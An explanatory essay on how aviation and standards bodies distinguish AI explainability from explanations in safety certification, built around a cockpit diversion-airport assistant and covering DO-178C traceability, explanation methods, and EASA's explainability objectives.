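# Explainability and Explanations in the Certification of Safety-Critical AI

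## How safety certification works, and what machine learning changes

In safety certification, an authority or an assessor it recognises examines the evidence that a product is safe enough for a stated use, and then permits that use. Aircraft, medical devices, cars and industrial control systems all go through some version of this process. The methods developed around software that people write line by line. An assessor who wants to know why such software behaves as it does can usually find the answer in its requirements, design and code. Machine learning replaces some of that code with models trained on data, which makes the reasons for the software's behaviour much harder to find.

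Regulators have responded by asking for explainability, a system's ability to let a given audience understand why it behaves as it does. An explanation is a piece of information that gives the reasons for an output or for the system's behaviour in a form people can understand. People can understand some systems that produce no explanations, and some systems produce fluent explanations that do not reflect how they work.

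### An assistant for choosing a diversion airport

One example is a cockpit assistant that helps the crew choose an airport when a flight diverts, meaning that it lands somewhere other than its planned destination. Planners name two alternate airports before departure, but a technical fault or a medical emergency can rule those out too, and the crew must then find another while flying. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, cites estimates that 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of flights in American and European airspace divert, and research in which the decision took up to 20 minutes. At 450 knots an aircraft covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so an airport within reach at the start may be out of reach at the end.

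Their prototype, from the German Aerospace Center, runs on a tablet in the cockpit. It evaluates 16 categories of information, including runways, forecast weather and traffic, and proposes the three most suitable airports in ranked order, but the pilot decides where to land. The pilot selects one of four modes (general awareness, medical, technical, or land as soon as possible), each of which weights the factors differently. A table lists the factors, with the most influential first. The pilot can also replace the third airport with another of their choice to see why it does worse.

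The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses such an assistant as an example in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the second issue of its concept paper on AI. EASA places the assistant in Level 1B, where the system supports a person's decision and the person keeps full authority. A display that only gathered and analysed information about the airports would be Level 1A. A system that automatically carried out the diversion after the pilot had chosen it would be Level 2A.

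Some researchers doubt that a recommendation is the right form of help. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, argues that systems that make recommendations go straight from input data to an end result, so they support only the last moment of a decision that develops over time. Explaining the final ranking does not resolve this problem, because the explanation also comes at the end.

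### Who applies, who approves, and what passes between them

A company that wants to sell the assistant as installed aircraft equipment must apply to EASA in the European Union or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The company is then called the applicant. The regulations set requirements for what the equipment must achieve. To show that the equipment meets a requirement, the applicant normally uses a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for that purpose.

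The usual means of compliance for airborne software is DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA issued in 2011 and whose European equivalent is ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The FAA document's European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows an applicant to propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the specific product.

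DO-178C lists objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence that would show they have been met. The applicant first submits a plan for meeting each objective. At the end, it submits a summary of what it did and an index that identifies the exact version of the software. The applicant keeps most of the evidence (specifications, code, test results, records of reviews), and the FAA may ask to see any of it. The regulator therefore judges a record of the work and inspects parts of it, but does not repeat the tests.

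The worse a failure could be, the more work the record must contain. A safety assessment of the whole system assigns the software a level from A, where failure could cause a catastrophic accident, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, Level C 62, Level D 26 and Level E none. Testing also becomes stricter as the potential harm increases. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

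IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, works on a similar principle. It covers systems such as a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs too high. Its four safety integrity levels depend on how much risk the function must remove, which reflects the likelihood of the hazard as well as its severity. A protective function that operates only occasionally must fail on fewer than one in ten demands at the lowest level and fewer than one in 10,000 at the highest. Nobody can measure design errors in software that finely in advance, so the standard grades development techniques by level instead, and it more strongly recommends tracing requirements at the higher levels.

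### Tracing requirements to code

One rule for the diversion assistant is that it must never propose an airport whose runway is too short. In a conventional program, this system requirement leads to a software requirement to compare the available runway length with the landing distance the aircraft needs. A more detailed requirement then states how to compute the needed distance, which grows if the flaps have failed, and what to do when the two lengths are equal. A few lines of code implement this. The tests include a runway slightly too short, one exactly long enough and one slightly longer.

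The applicant records a link at every step. Each requirement must lead to code and tests, and each piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Under the Level A rules, as described in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), code with no requirement behind it counts as "extraneous" and is recorded as a certification finding even if it works correctly. This check would reveal a forgotten line that gave extra points to airports in one country. NASA recommends the same practice in its software handbook, adding that the links help engineers identify everything a changed requirement affects.

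Traceability let assessors understand systems that produced no explanations. An assessor who asks why the program rejected an airport can follow the links from the code to the runway rule, and from the rule to the hazard that prompted it. *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) calls such traceability the "backbone evidence" that safety engineers in the car industry give to outside assessors.

Tracing shows that the code does what the requirements specify and nothing else, but the requirements may be wrong. The trace records help engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, but a pilot cannot consult them in flight, and a fully traced program may still rank airports in an order that puzzles the crew.

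### What training changes

When a neural network does the ranking, engineers choose a function f with many adjustable parameters, or weights, w. They collect examples that each pair a flight situation x with the ranking y that experts consider right. A training procedure then adjusts the weights to minimize the total error, Σ L(f(x; w), y), where L measures how far the network's ranking is from the experts'.

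The engineers wrote the training procedure and chose the data, but nobody wrote the rule that the finished network follows. If the experts always avoided short runways, the network has probably learned to avoid them too. That behaviour is spread over many weights that also handle weather and fuel, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement the runway requirement. Zietsman observes that the training process and the weights have replaced source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. EASA (2026) similarly writes, in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it."

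Borg asks whether a trace link that reaches a network should end at the code that calls a machine-learning library, the network's architecture, its weights or particular training examples, and suspects that assessors may want several of these. Each link is easy to record, but none of them does what the link to the runway comparison did. The older tests also become less useful. The program that runs a typical network is a short series of multiplications and additions, so a single input can execute nearly every statement in it, and full coverage provides almost no information about the network's behaviour.

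Zietsman also blames non-determinism, where the same input can produce different outputs. This applies to language models that select words partly at random. But a network with fixed weights, running on suitable hardware, can give the same ranking for the same input every time and still be just as hard to trace, so non-determinism is not the main problem.

Designers can preserve part of the chain by keeping the runway rule in conventional code that removes unsuitable airports before the network ranks the rest. An assessor can then trace that rule in the old way. However, the order in which the pilot sees the remaining airports still comes from the network's weights.

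For the learned part, EASA proposes learning assurance, which consists of planned activities that give confidence that errors in a learning process have been found and corrected. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped process that adds a second V for data and training. The developers derive data requirements from the system's requirements, collect and label the data, train candidate models, and evaluate the chosen one on test data kept apart from training. They then transfer the model to the aircraft's hardware, check that it still performs as well there, and verify separately that the data were complete, representative and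 correctly used.

The W-shaped process partly replaces reasons with measurements. At the end, an assessor knows which conditions the data covered and how often the model was right, but may still not know why the model selects one airport over another. Cima and colleagues treated it as an open question whether explanation methods can fill that gap, and set out to identify gaps in learning assurance that such methods could fill, "if any". EASA nonetheless has separate objectives for explainability.

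EASA has also limited how much can depend on a learned component. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have fitted some learned systems, including one that classifies runway signs, into conventional assurance up to Level C, and that standard verification is insufficient above that level. EASA set the same limit in 2024. It would at first accept no learned component at Level A or B, and it required the model to be frozen at approval. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its newer framework also limits criticality at first and excludes systems that continue to learn. The proposed rules date from November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments on them.

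### Ways of explaining a model

Explanations of a learned model differ first in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the assistant put airport A first on this flight. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, such as how much weather affects its output across all flights. The pilot mostly needs local explanations. A certifier needs to know how the model will behave on future flights, which is hard to infer even from many local explanations.

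Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One well-known method uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose airport A scores 50 when the model has neither the weather nor the flight time, 70 with the weather alone, 60 with the flight time alone and 90 with both. Weather adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. Flight time adds 10 or 20 and gets 15. The two values sum to 40, exactly the rise from 50 to 90. For n inputs, the value of input i is

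φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S. Sixteen inputs already give 65,536 sets, so practical tools usually estimate the sum. A network also cannot normally run with an input missing. The analyst has to put something in its place, often values drawn from other flights, and different substitutes can produce different attributions.

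Saliency maps serve a similar purpose for images. A common version computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shows the result as a heat map over the image. If the assistant used a weather radar image, the map might highlight a storm near the airport. EASA lists saliency maps among possible methods for explaining single outputs. It also lists local approximation, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. EASA calls the list illustrative, since the methods apply mainly to networks that process images.

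A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, preferably a small one, that would have altered the result. For example, with eight knots less crosswind, airport B would have ranked first. This suits a pilot who had expected airport B. However, there may be many such changes, and some describe situations that could not occur.

Other methods use examples. The assistant could show past diversions that the model treats as similar to the current one, or an analyst could estimate which training examples most affected the ranking. The pilot or analyst still has to work out how the cases are alike.

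All of these are usually post-hoc explanations, built by analysing a model after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to understand from its own structure, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum. The German prototype is close to this. Niermann and colleagues describe a ranking that comes from weighted factors, so a table of those factors and their weights can show the actual calculation. For a neural network, the same kind of table would be a reconstruction of the calculation, and it could be wrong without the pilot being able to tell from looking at it.

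Generated text is the easiest form of explanation to read. A fixed template can turn computed values into a sentence, and a language model can write more freely, for example "Airport A has the better forecast and a hospital nearby." A language model that receives only the flight data and the final ranking can write that sentence without any information about how the network arrived at the ranking.

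## The capability and its instances: how the two are defined

When a language model writes the reasons for a diversion assistant's ranking, whether the assistant counts as explainable depends on the definition. Some definitions require a system to express its reasons, while others require only that people can find them out. They also differ on whether the reasons must be the ones that produced the ranking.

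### From expressing reasons to letting people understand them

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines explainability as a property of a system that expresses the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Because the system has to express these factors, an assistant that ranked airports by a short formula and displayed only the ranking would not clearly qualify, even if an engineer could easily read the formula.

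The same committee worded its definition differently in the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). The specification defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that explainability methods include ways of enabling interpretations as well as ways of producing explanations. The text published in September 2025 kept the definition and the note from the final draft in March.

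ISO/IEC's final draft defines an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a form people can understand. An interpretation is the result of a person understanding those reasons, whether through an explanation or by observing the system directly. An engineer who reads the formula and sees why airport A came first therefore has an interpretation without having been given an explanation. TS 6254 defines explainability relative to a given audience, so the assistant with the formula is explainable to that engineer but may not be explainable to a pilot.

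The draft also distinguishes access to a model from understanding it. It calls a model intrinsically interpretable when the model represents its decision process in a form people can understand, which a structure of millions of parameters usually does not. Publishing a network's weights would therefore not make the network explainable. EASA also treats explainability as a capability, but its wording puts more emphasis on the information people receive.

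### Rationale and justification

The draft of TS 6254 recognises two kinds of reasons. A rationale for a decision identifies causes that affected the system's choice. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision over the alternatives, whether or not that information affected the system's choice.

Suppose a passenger has a heart attack and a neural network ranks airport A first for a diversion. Airport A has a clear forecast and a cardiac hospital ten minutes from the runway, which are enough to justify going there. But the network may have ranked A first because the crews in its training data usually diverted there. In that case, the crews' habit is the rationale, and the hospital is only a justification. On another flight, the hospital might be both the rationale and a justification. If the rationale is a bad reason, an accurate explanation would reveal a fault in the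 system.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability*, draw a related distinction between descriptive explanations, which show how a model produced its output, and normative ones, which give good reasons for it. Technical methods supply the descriptive kind. They can show that a model gives one feature a large weight, but the people who chose the data and the training targets have to argue that it should. For example, the developer of a self-driving car may accept many false alarms so that the car overlooks fewer pedestrians. An analysis of the trained network can show the consequences of that choice, but the developer still has to defend it.

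Under TS 6254, both rationales and justifications count as reasons, so a system that always offered a sound justification could arguably count as explainable even if none of its justifications had affected its decisions. The phrase "reasons for the system's behaviour" suggests causes, but the draft's overview explicitly includes justifications. It also lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" as one purpose of explainability, which only a rationale can serve. An applicant who cites the specification should therefore state which kind of reason the system provides.

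The specification also divides verification into two tasks: evaluating the explainability component, and using explainability to evaluate the system. It makes the same division for development and deployment. For the diversion assistant, evaluating the component could mean changing the forecast for airport A and checking whether the importance the display gives to weather matches the resulting change in the ranking. It could also mean asking pilots how they interpreted the display. Using explainability to evaluate the system could mean checking the displayed factors for a flaw in the ranking, such as an airport ranking higher because of its name.

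Testers need to evaluate the component first. If the display leaves out the airport's name whenever the name affects the ranking, a search through a thousand displays will find no flaw. A faulty display could also lead engineers to repair a network that works properly. The draft offers one measure for such checks, behavioural accuracy, which is how closely the outcomes an explanation implies match the system's actual decisions. A good match does not prove that the explanation gives the system's rationale, since different reasons can lead to the same airport.

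### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the existence of an explanation apart from its quality. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
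- **Meaningful:** the intended users can understand its explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** an explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A false or unintelligible explanation still satisfies the explanation principle. The sentence about the forecast and the hospital satisfies it and is probably meaningful to a pilot, but it fails explanation accuracy if the network ranked the airports for other reasons. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. The assistant could report its reasons correctly or incorrectly regardless of whether it chose the best airport.

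Knowledge limits concern the system's operation more than its explanations. The NIST report gives the example of a bird classifier that is shown a picture of an apple and answers that it found no bird, which is both an answer and an explanation. A diversion assistant with a forecast several hours out of date could decline to rank the airports and give the old forecast as the reason.

NIST, unlike TS 6254, requires an explainable system to have an explanation. This requirement is much looser than it seems, because a system that only "contains" an explanation meets it. Phillips and colleagues treat a decision tree or a regression model as its own explanation, since a person can follow an input through it. Under NIST's definition, the assistant with the formula would count as explainable if people had access to the formula. In practice the two documents classify this assistant the same way but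 use the word "explanation" differently. TS 6254's usage suits certification better, because it lets an assessor record both that engineers understand a system and that the system gives its users no explanation.

### Definitions from requirements engineering

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do and how well it must do it. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, proposed treating explainability as a quality of the whole system, like security or usability. Their long-term aim was a standard process for certifying it. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, restate their definition together with later ones. It has two steps:

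1. E is an explanation of X, with respect to aspect Y, if any representative member of group G who processes E in context C comes to understand that aspect of X.
2. A system S is explainable in these respects if some means M is able to produce such an E in context C.

For the diversion assistant, S is the assistant, X is its ranking on one flight, and Y is why it ranked A above B. G might be airline pilots, C a cockpit with ten minutes left to decide, and M the display. If C is instead an accident investigation and M is an engineer with the flight's logs, the assistant may be explainable there but not in the cockpit. A claim that the assistant is explainable is too vague to test if it leaves out these variables.

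*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), an earlier paper by two members of the same group, gives the reasoning behind several of them. Bohlender and Köhl imagine a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because of an accident. The log of traffic messages contains the reason, but an average driver could not read it. A symbol on the map would give the same information in a usable form. Bohlender and Köhl refer to representative members of a group so that the symbol still counts as an explanation for drivers in general, even if one driver cannot read maps.

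The means can be a manual, a human expert or the system itself. In the last case, Bohlender and Köhl call the system self-explainable, which makes self-explanation a special case of explainability. They require a means that can produce the explanation, since an explanation that exists only in theory helps nobody. They acknowledge the objection that the ability to explain may not be enough if the means does not explain when asked. Adding a context to the definition partly answers this objection. An engineer who could explain the ranking only next week cannot help a crew that has to choose an airport now, so the assistant is not explainable by that means in that context.

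Later definitions focus less on the capability and more on the single explanation. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed competing definitions with philosophers and psychologists. They define a system as explainable when an explainer enables the addressee to understand some aspect of it "by giving a corpus of information". *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) simplifies this and calls a system explainable if the addressee receives an explanation that enables understanding. Read literally, that would make the diversion assistant explainable only while the pilot had its display open. Such a definition is of little use to a certifier, who has to approve the assistant before pilots use it in flight.

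*Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2024) proposes treating explainability as one of the system's functions instead of as a quality. This is practical because a tester can easily check a function such as "show the five most influential factors within two seconds". But the assistant could pass that test on every flight while showing factors that were wrong or that no pilot understood, so passing can support a claim of explainability but does not establish it.

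Leue and colleagues make two changes to the definition. First, they allow one system to explain another, each with its own context. In their example, a smart coffee machine fails to fill an order because it is being cleaned, and a phone app later tells the owner why. Second, they require correctness, so an explanation consists of "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. They concede that an explanation can be incorrect, but consider explanations based on false information undesirable.

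That concession is a good reason to leave correctness out of the definition. An assessor who finds a false sentence on the pilot's display can then call it an explanation and reject it for lack of faithfulness, meaning that it does not reflect the computation behind the ranking. Otherwise, the assessor would need another name for it. The demand for proof is also hard to meet. Leue and colleagues want explanations that follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, but admit that models of the surroundings involve idealisation. For a neural network, engineers usually lack a correct model that people can also understand.

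### One flight and every flight

An explanation is a single piece of information, whereas a claim of explainability usually covers many cases, most of them still in the future. The difference is easiest to see when the definition from Köhl and colleagues is applied to a whole range of flights. Let D be the set of flights within the assistant's operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. The claim is then

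for every flight d in D, there is an explanation E that M can produce in context C and that lets group G understand the ranking on flight d.

A good explanation on one flight establishes the claim for that flight only, but a single flight on which M can produce no explanation is enough to refute the claim about D as a whole. An applicant would therefore probably make the claim for a proportion of flights, perhaps 99 per cent, or restrict D to the conditions in which the explanations work.

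Global explanations complicate this slightly because a single statement, such as "The assistant never proposes an airport whose runway is too short", can cover every flight. It is still one piece of information about one aspect, and a pilot who knows it may not know why A ranked above B. Chazette and colleagues, following Köhl's group, note that a system can be explainable in one respect and not in another. If only the runway rule is in conventional code, engineers can explain every rejection under that rule but perhaps none of the rankings.

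### Four versions of the diversion assistant

Being explainable and giving explanations are separate properties, so a diversion assistant can combine them in four ways.

One version is explainable and gives explanations. Suppose it scores each airport out of 100 for weather, closeness and medical care, and weights these scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Airport A scores 80, 60 and 90, for a weighted total of 76. Airport B scores 70, 90 and 50, for a weighted total of 72. A table shows the pilot how each factor contributes to A's 4-point lead: A gains 5 points over B for weather, loses 9 for closeness and gains 8 for medical care.

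If the developers remove the table and keep the formula, the assistant no longer gives explanations, but it is still explainable to its engineers, who can reconstruct any ranking from the inputs. A pilot who learned the formula on the ground could do the same, but probably not while handling an emergency. The change therefore matters much more to the pilot than to the certifier. Conventional, fully traced avionics software is also often explainable to its engineers without giving explanations.

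A third version gives explanations without being explainable. A neural network ranks the airports, and a language model writes the reasons using only the flight data and the ranking. For the flight with the heart attack, the language model writes that A has a clear forecast and a cardiac hospital nearby. Both facts are true, and together they justify the choice, but the network ranked A first by default, not because of them.

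The sentence is a justification, so it can still support the decision it accompanies. The pilot can check the forecast and the hospital, and may rightly go to A because of them. But only the rationale helps people predict the assistant's next decision, and using the sentence for that can do harm. Suppose there is fog at A on a later flight. The network ranks A first again, for the same reason as before, and the language model now mentions A's long runway. A pilot who had read a dozen explanations about weather would expect the assistant to take fog into account, and a certifier who had read the same dozen might approve it for use in fog.

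The fourth version shows only the network's ranking. The assistant gives no reasons, and nobody can find out why A came first. A certifier has to rely on learning assurance and on how often the network was right in testing, and the pilot has to judge A from other information. This version is no more explainable than the one with the language model, but its lack of reasons is obvious.

The network in these last two versions is unexplainable only with the means now available. In the definition from Köhl and colleagues, M can be separate from the model it explains. If researchers built a tool that reliably recovered the reasons for the network's outputs in a form engineers could understand, the network would become explainable to engineers without changing its weights. An applicant should therefore name the tool in the claim, and a change to the tool would require a new assessment.

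The definitions disagree most about the formula without a table and the network with an unrelated justification:

| Definition | Formula that shows only the ranking | Network with a sound but unrelated justification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Doubtful, because the system does not express its factors | No, because the stated factors did not influence the result |
| TS 6254 (ISO/IEC) | Yes, for people who can understand the formula | Arguably yes, because justifications count as reasons |
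| Phillips and colleagues | Yes, if people have access to the formula | It has an explanation, but the explanation is inaccurate |
| Köhl and colleagues | Yes, if some means can convey the reasons to the audience in its context | No, if the aspect is why the network chose A |
| Leue and colleagues | Yes, if the assistant or another system can explain it | No, because the text is incorrect about the choice |

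The disagreement over the network is the most serious of these for certification. A company could cite TS 6254 for an assistant whose explanations never describe its reasons, and an assessor who accepted the claim would learn very little about how the assistant behaves.

### Can anyone check the capability itself?

A sceptic could object that assessors observe only explanations, never explainability. They see what the assistant displayed on some flights and infer what it would display on others. On this view, "explainability" is just a name for a good record of explanations, and regulators could drop the word and regulate the explanations. The state of the field supports this objection. *XAI Handbook* (2021) reports that researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether a model is explainable, and that they use "explanation" for things as different as an approximation of a complex model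 and an assignment of causal responsibility.

Sampling alone is also weak evidence. If explanations fail on a proportion p of flights, the chance that n randomly chosen flights reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5 per cent. An assessor who found no failures in 300 flights could be fairly confident that explanations fail on fewer than 1 per cent of flights. To be as confident that they fail on fewer than one flight in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 flights without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles future flights, but pilots need a diversion assistant most in unusual emergencies.

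Assessors can also use the assistant's design as evidence, which can settle some questions before anyone reads an explanation. Bohlender and Köhl observe that a means of explanation has to be a reliable source of information about the system, and presumably needs deep access to its internals. An assessor can check for this access by tracing which data reach the component that writes the text. If the component receives only the flight data and the final ranking, it has no access to how the network produced that ranking, however plausible its explanations are. Access alone doesn't make the explanations reliable, because the component may still misread or omit what it receives.

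The structure of a simple model provides stronger evidence. With the weighted formula, A's lead over B is

Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of factor i and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two airports' scores for it. Each term is exactly what one factor contributed, on every flight the assistant will ever handle. The assessor needs tests to confirm that the software implements the formula, but does not need to sample explanations to learn whether the reasons are available. This argument covers the ranking and stops at the scores. If a neural network produced the weather score from radar images, the formula would show how much weather mattered and not why the weather at A scored 80.

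None of this shows that a pilot will understand the reasons, because understanding also depends on what the pilot has learned. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists a user's manual among the ways to explain a whole algorithm, and the audience's expertise and time constraints among the factors that determine the right explanation. A definition of interpretability proposed on the AI Standards Hub website notes that people may need training to understand the information. An applicant can therefore support its claim with the training course as well as the display.

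Testers can check the result without showing pilots any explanations. After the course, they could give pilots the data for flights the pilots have not seen and ask which airport the assistant will rank first and what change would put another airport ahead. Because this tests the pilots' understanding directly, it could show that an assistant is explainable to trained crews even though it gives no explanations, or that it is not explainable to them despite giving fluent ones.

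Such a test still needs careful design. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish genuine understanding from the feeling of having understood, and warn against measuring understanding only by its effects. An engineer who is given the fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding the bug. Similarly, pilots could score well by remembering that the assistant usually picks the largest airport, so the test flights would have to include cases where that shortcut fails. The claim also depends on the pilots' training, because an assistant that is explainable to pilots after a three-day course may not be explainable to pilots who have only read a leaflet.

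Assessors can therefore learn about explainability from more than explanations, contrary to the objection. For a simple model, they can establish from its design and structure that the reasons for its outputs are available on every flight. They still have to test whether people understand those reasons, and the objection holds here because the tests cover only a sample of people and flights. It applies most strongly to large neural networks, because an assessor can learn little about their reasons from their structure, and training cannot teach pilots reasons that the engineers do not know. Unless a tool can recover those reasons reliably, an assessor of such a network depends mostly on samples of its behaviour and its explanations.

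## Aviation: what the European regulator asks of the system and of its explanations

EASA distinguishes explainability from explanations in a short note to the second issue of its concept paper on AI, which it published in March 2024. It defines explainability as a system's capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is the information that a particular use of this capability produces.

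EASA's requirement is stricter in one respect than the ISO/IEC specification, under which a sound justification arguably counts, because EASA asks for information about how the system produces its results. Suppose an assistant combines a network that ranks airport A first only because it has learned to favour A with a language model that mentions A's cardiac hospital. This assistant lacks explainability in EASA's sense, even if everything on the display is true. It is less clear whether checking the assistant against EASA's detailed objectives would reveal the problem.

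The concept paper is guidance until EASA adopts rules, and EASA can apply parts of it to an individual certification project. EASA reported in its May 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product whose features the existing rules do not cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework because the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

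EASA admits that current machine learning may not be able to meet some of the agency's objectives. Where applicants cannot open the "black box" far enough, the agency expects them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways.

### What engineers need and what pilots need

EASA divides explainability by audience. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Operational explainability is for people who use the system in service, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA's first concept paper, from 2021, covered both in one chapter. The 2024 issue places development explainability beside learning assurance and makes operational explainability part of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

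Engineers and investigators want to know in detail which inputs cause which outputs, where the model performs badly and whether the data have given it an unwanted bias. Much of this would be useless to a pilot, who needs to understand the system's decisions and anticipate its behaviour. EASA also expects explanations to build users' trust, but acknowledges that some will not; a message that the assistant has malfunctioned, for example, should make the pilot trust it less.

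EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for development explainability, since explaining a model is impractical without grounds for confidence in its performance. It sets separate objectives for explainability because it accepts that learning assurance may not make a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough.

### How the need changes with the system's authority

EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at every level of AI, with the amount depending mainly on how serious a failure could be. The need for operational explainability depends on how authority is divided between the system and the person:

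| Level | Division of authority | EASA's example | Explanations for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supplies information and the person decides | A display that detects nearby traffic | No more than existing equipment gives |
| 1B | The system supports a decision and the person makes it | An assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The system carries out agreed tasks under the person's oversight | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, without taking too much effort to absorb |
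| 2B | The system and the person share strategies and redistribute tasks | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate towards a common goal |
| 3A | The system acts alone and the person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B | The system acts without a user | A fully autonomous flight | None |

The need for explanations during operation grows with the system's authority until Level 3B, where it disappears because nobody is left to receive them. Engineers and investigators would still need to understand a fully autonomous aircraft, and they could not ask a pilot what the system had displayed.

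At Level 1A, EASA relies on existing rules for cockpit design. The specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, requires a flight deck that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage the errors that still occur. For air traffic control, EASA reviewed the main European regulation and found no requirement to consider human factors in the design of controllers' equipment, so it refers applicants to existing assessment methods instead.

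### Nineteen objectives

EASA numbers its explainability objectives EXP-01 to EXP-19. The first nine concern development explainability and the other ten operational explainability, but both groups mix demands on the capability with other demands. EASA does not sort them this way itself:

| Objectives | What the applicant should do | What the demand concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and 02 | Identify the audiences other than end users, and what each needs | The capability |
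| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods | The capability |
| EXP-04 to 07 | Indicate confidence, and monitor inputs, outputs and confidence | The model's limits |
| EXP-08 and 09 | Record the monitoring results and other operational data | The capability, after the flight |
| EXP-10 | Determine which outputs need explaining to the user | The capability |
| EXP-11 to 13 | Make explanations clear, relevant and suitably detailed | Explanations |
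| EXP-14 and 16 | Let users adjust the detail and ask for more | The capability |
| EXP-15 | Decide when explanations appear | Explanations |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | Explanations |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Prepare users for monitoring alerts, and warn them of unsafe conditions | The model's limits |

Only five objectives concern the explanations themselves. Of these, EXP-17 is the only one directly about whether an explanation is correct.

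EASA's wording sometimes blurs its own distinction between explainability and explanations. EXP-15, for instance, concerns the time when "the explainability will be available to the end user", although by EASA's note, what appears at a certain time is an explanation. An applicant could conclude that a menu that is always available satisfies EXP-15, while a human-factors specialist might expect the reasons to appear before the pilot has to choose.

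### Audiences and methods

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists the people, other than end users, who need to understand the system, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. For the diversion assistant, the list might include the engineers who train the network, the airline's maintenance staff, EASA's specialists and accident investigators. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each group needs. EASA expects the answers to support at least these three goals: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, finding bias that remains in the model, and showing that the model has no unintended behaviours.

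Under EXP-03, the applicant documents the methods that meet those needs. EASA divides them into global and local methods, as does *CoDANN II*, its report with Daedalean. For an image network, a global method might find the images that most strongly activate a particular part of it. The diversion assistant works mostly with numbers, so its engineers would need other methods, such as Shapley values.

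EASA describes explanations of a single output as "post hoc" and those of a whole model as "a priori". "Post hoc" more commonly covers any analysis of a trained network, including analysis of the whole model. An applicant who writes "a priori" could therefore seem to claim that people can understand the model directly.

The explainability methods have to satisfy the needs from EXP-02, but EASA sets no minimum accuracy for them and calls this a key area of current research. An applicant could therefore document an attribution method that overlooks the influence of an airport's name, and report finding no bias. An assessor would notice the mistake only by testing the method.

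The applicant has to revisit some of this work when reusing an approved model. If the airline installs the assistant in a different aircraft type, EASA expects the audiences and their needs to stay the same, but the applicant needs to reassess the methods and the monitoring. If the same model moves to a new computer, the methods can stay the same, but EXP-04 to EXP-09 still apply.

### Confidence, monitoring and records

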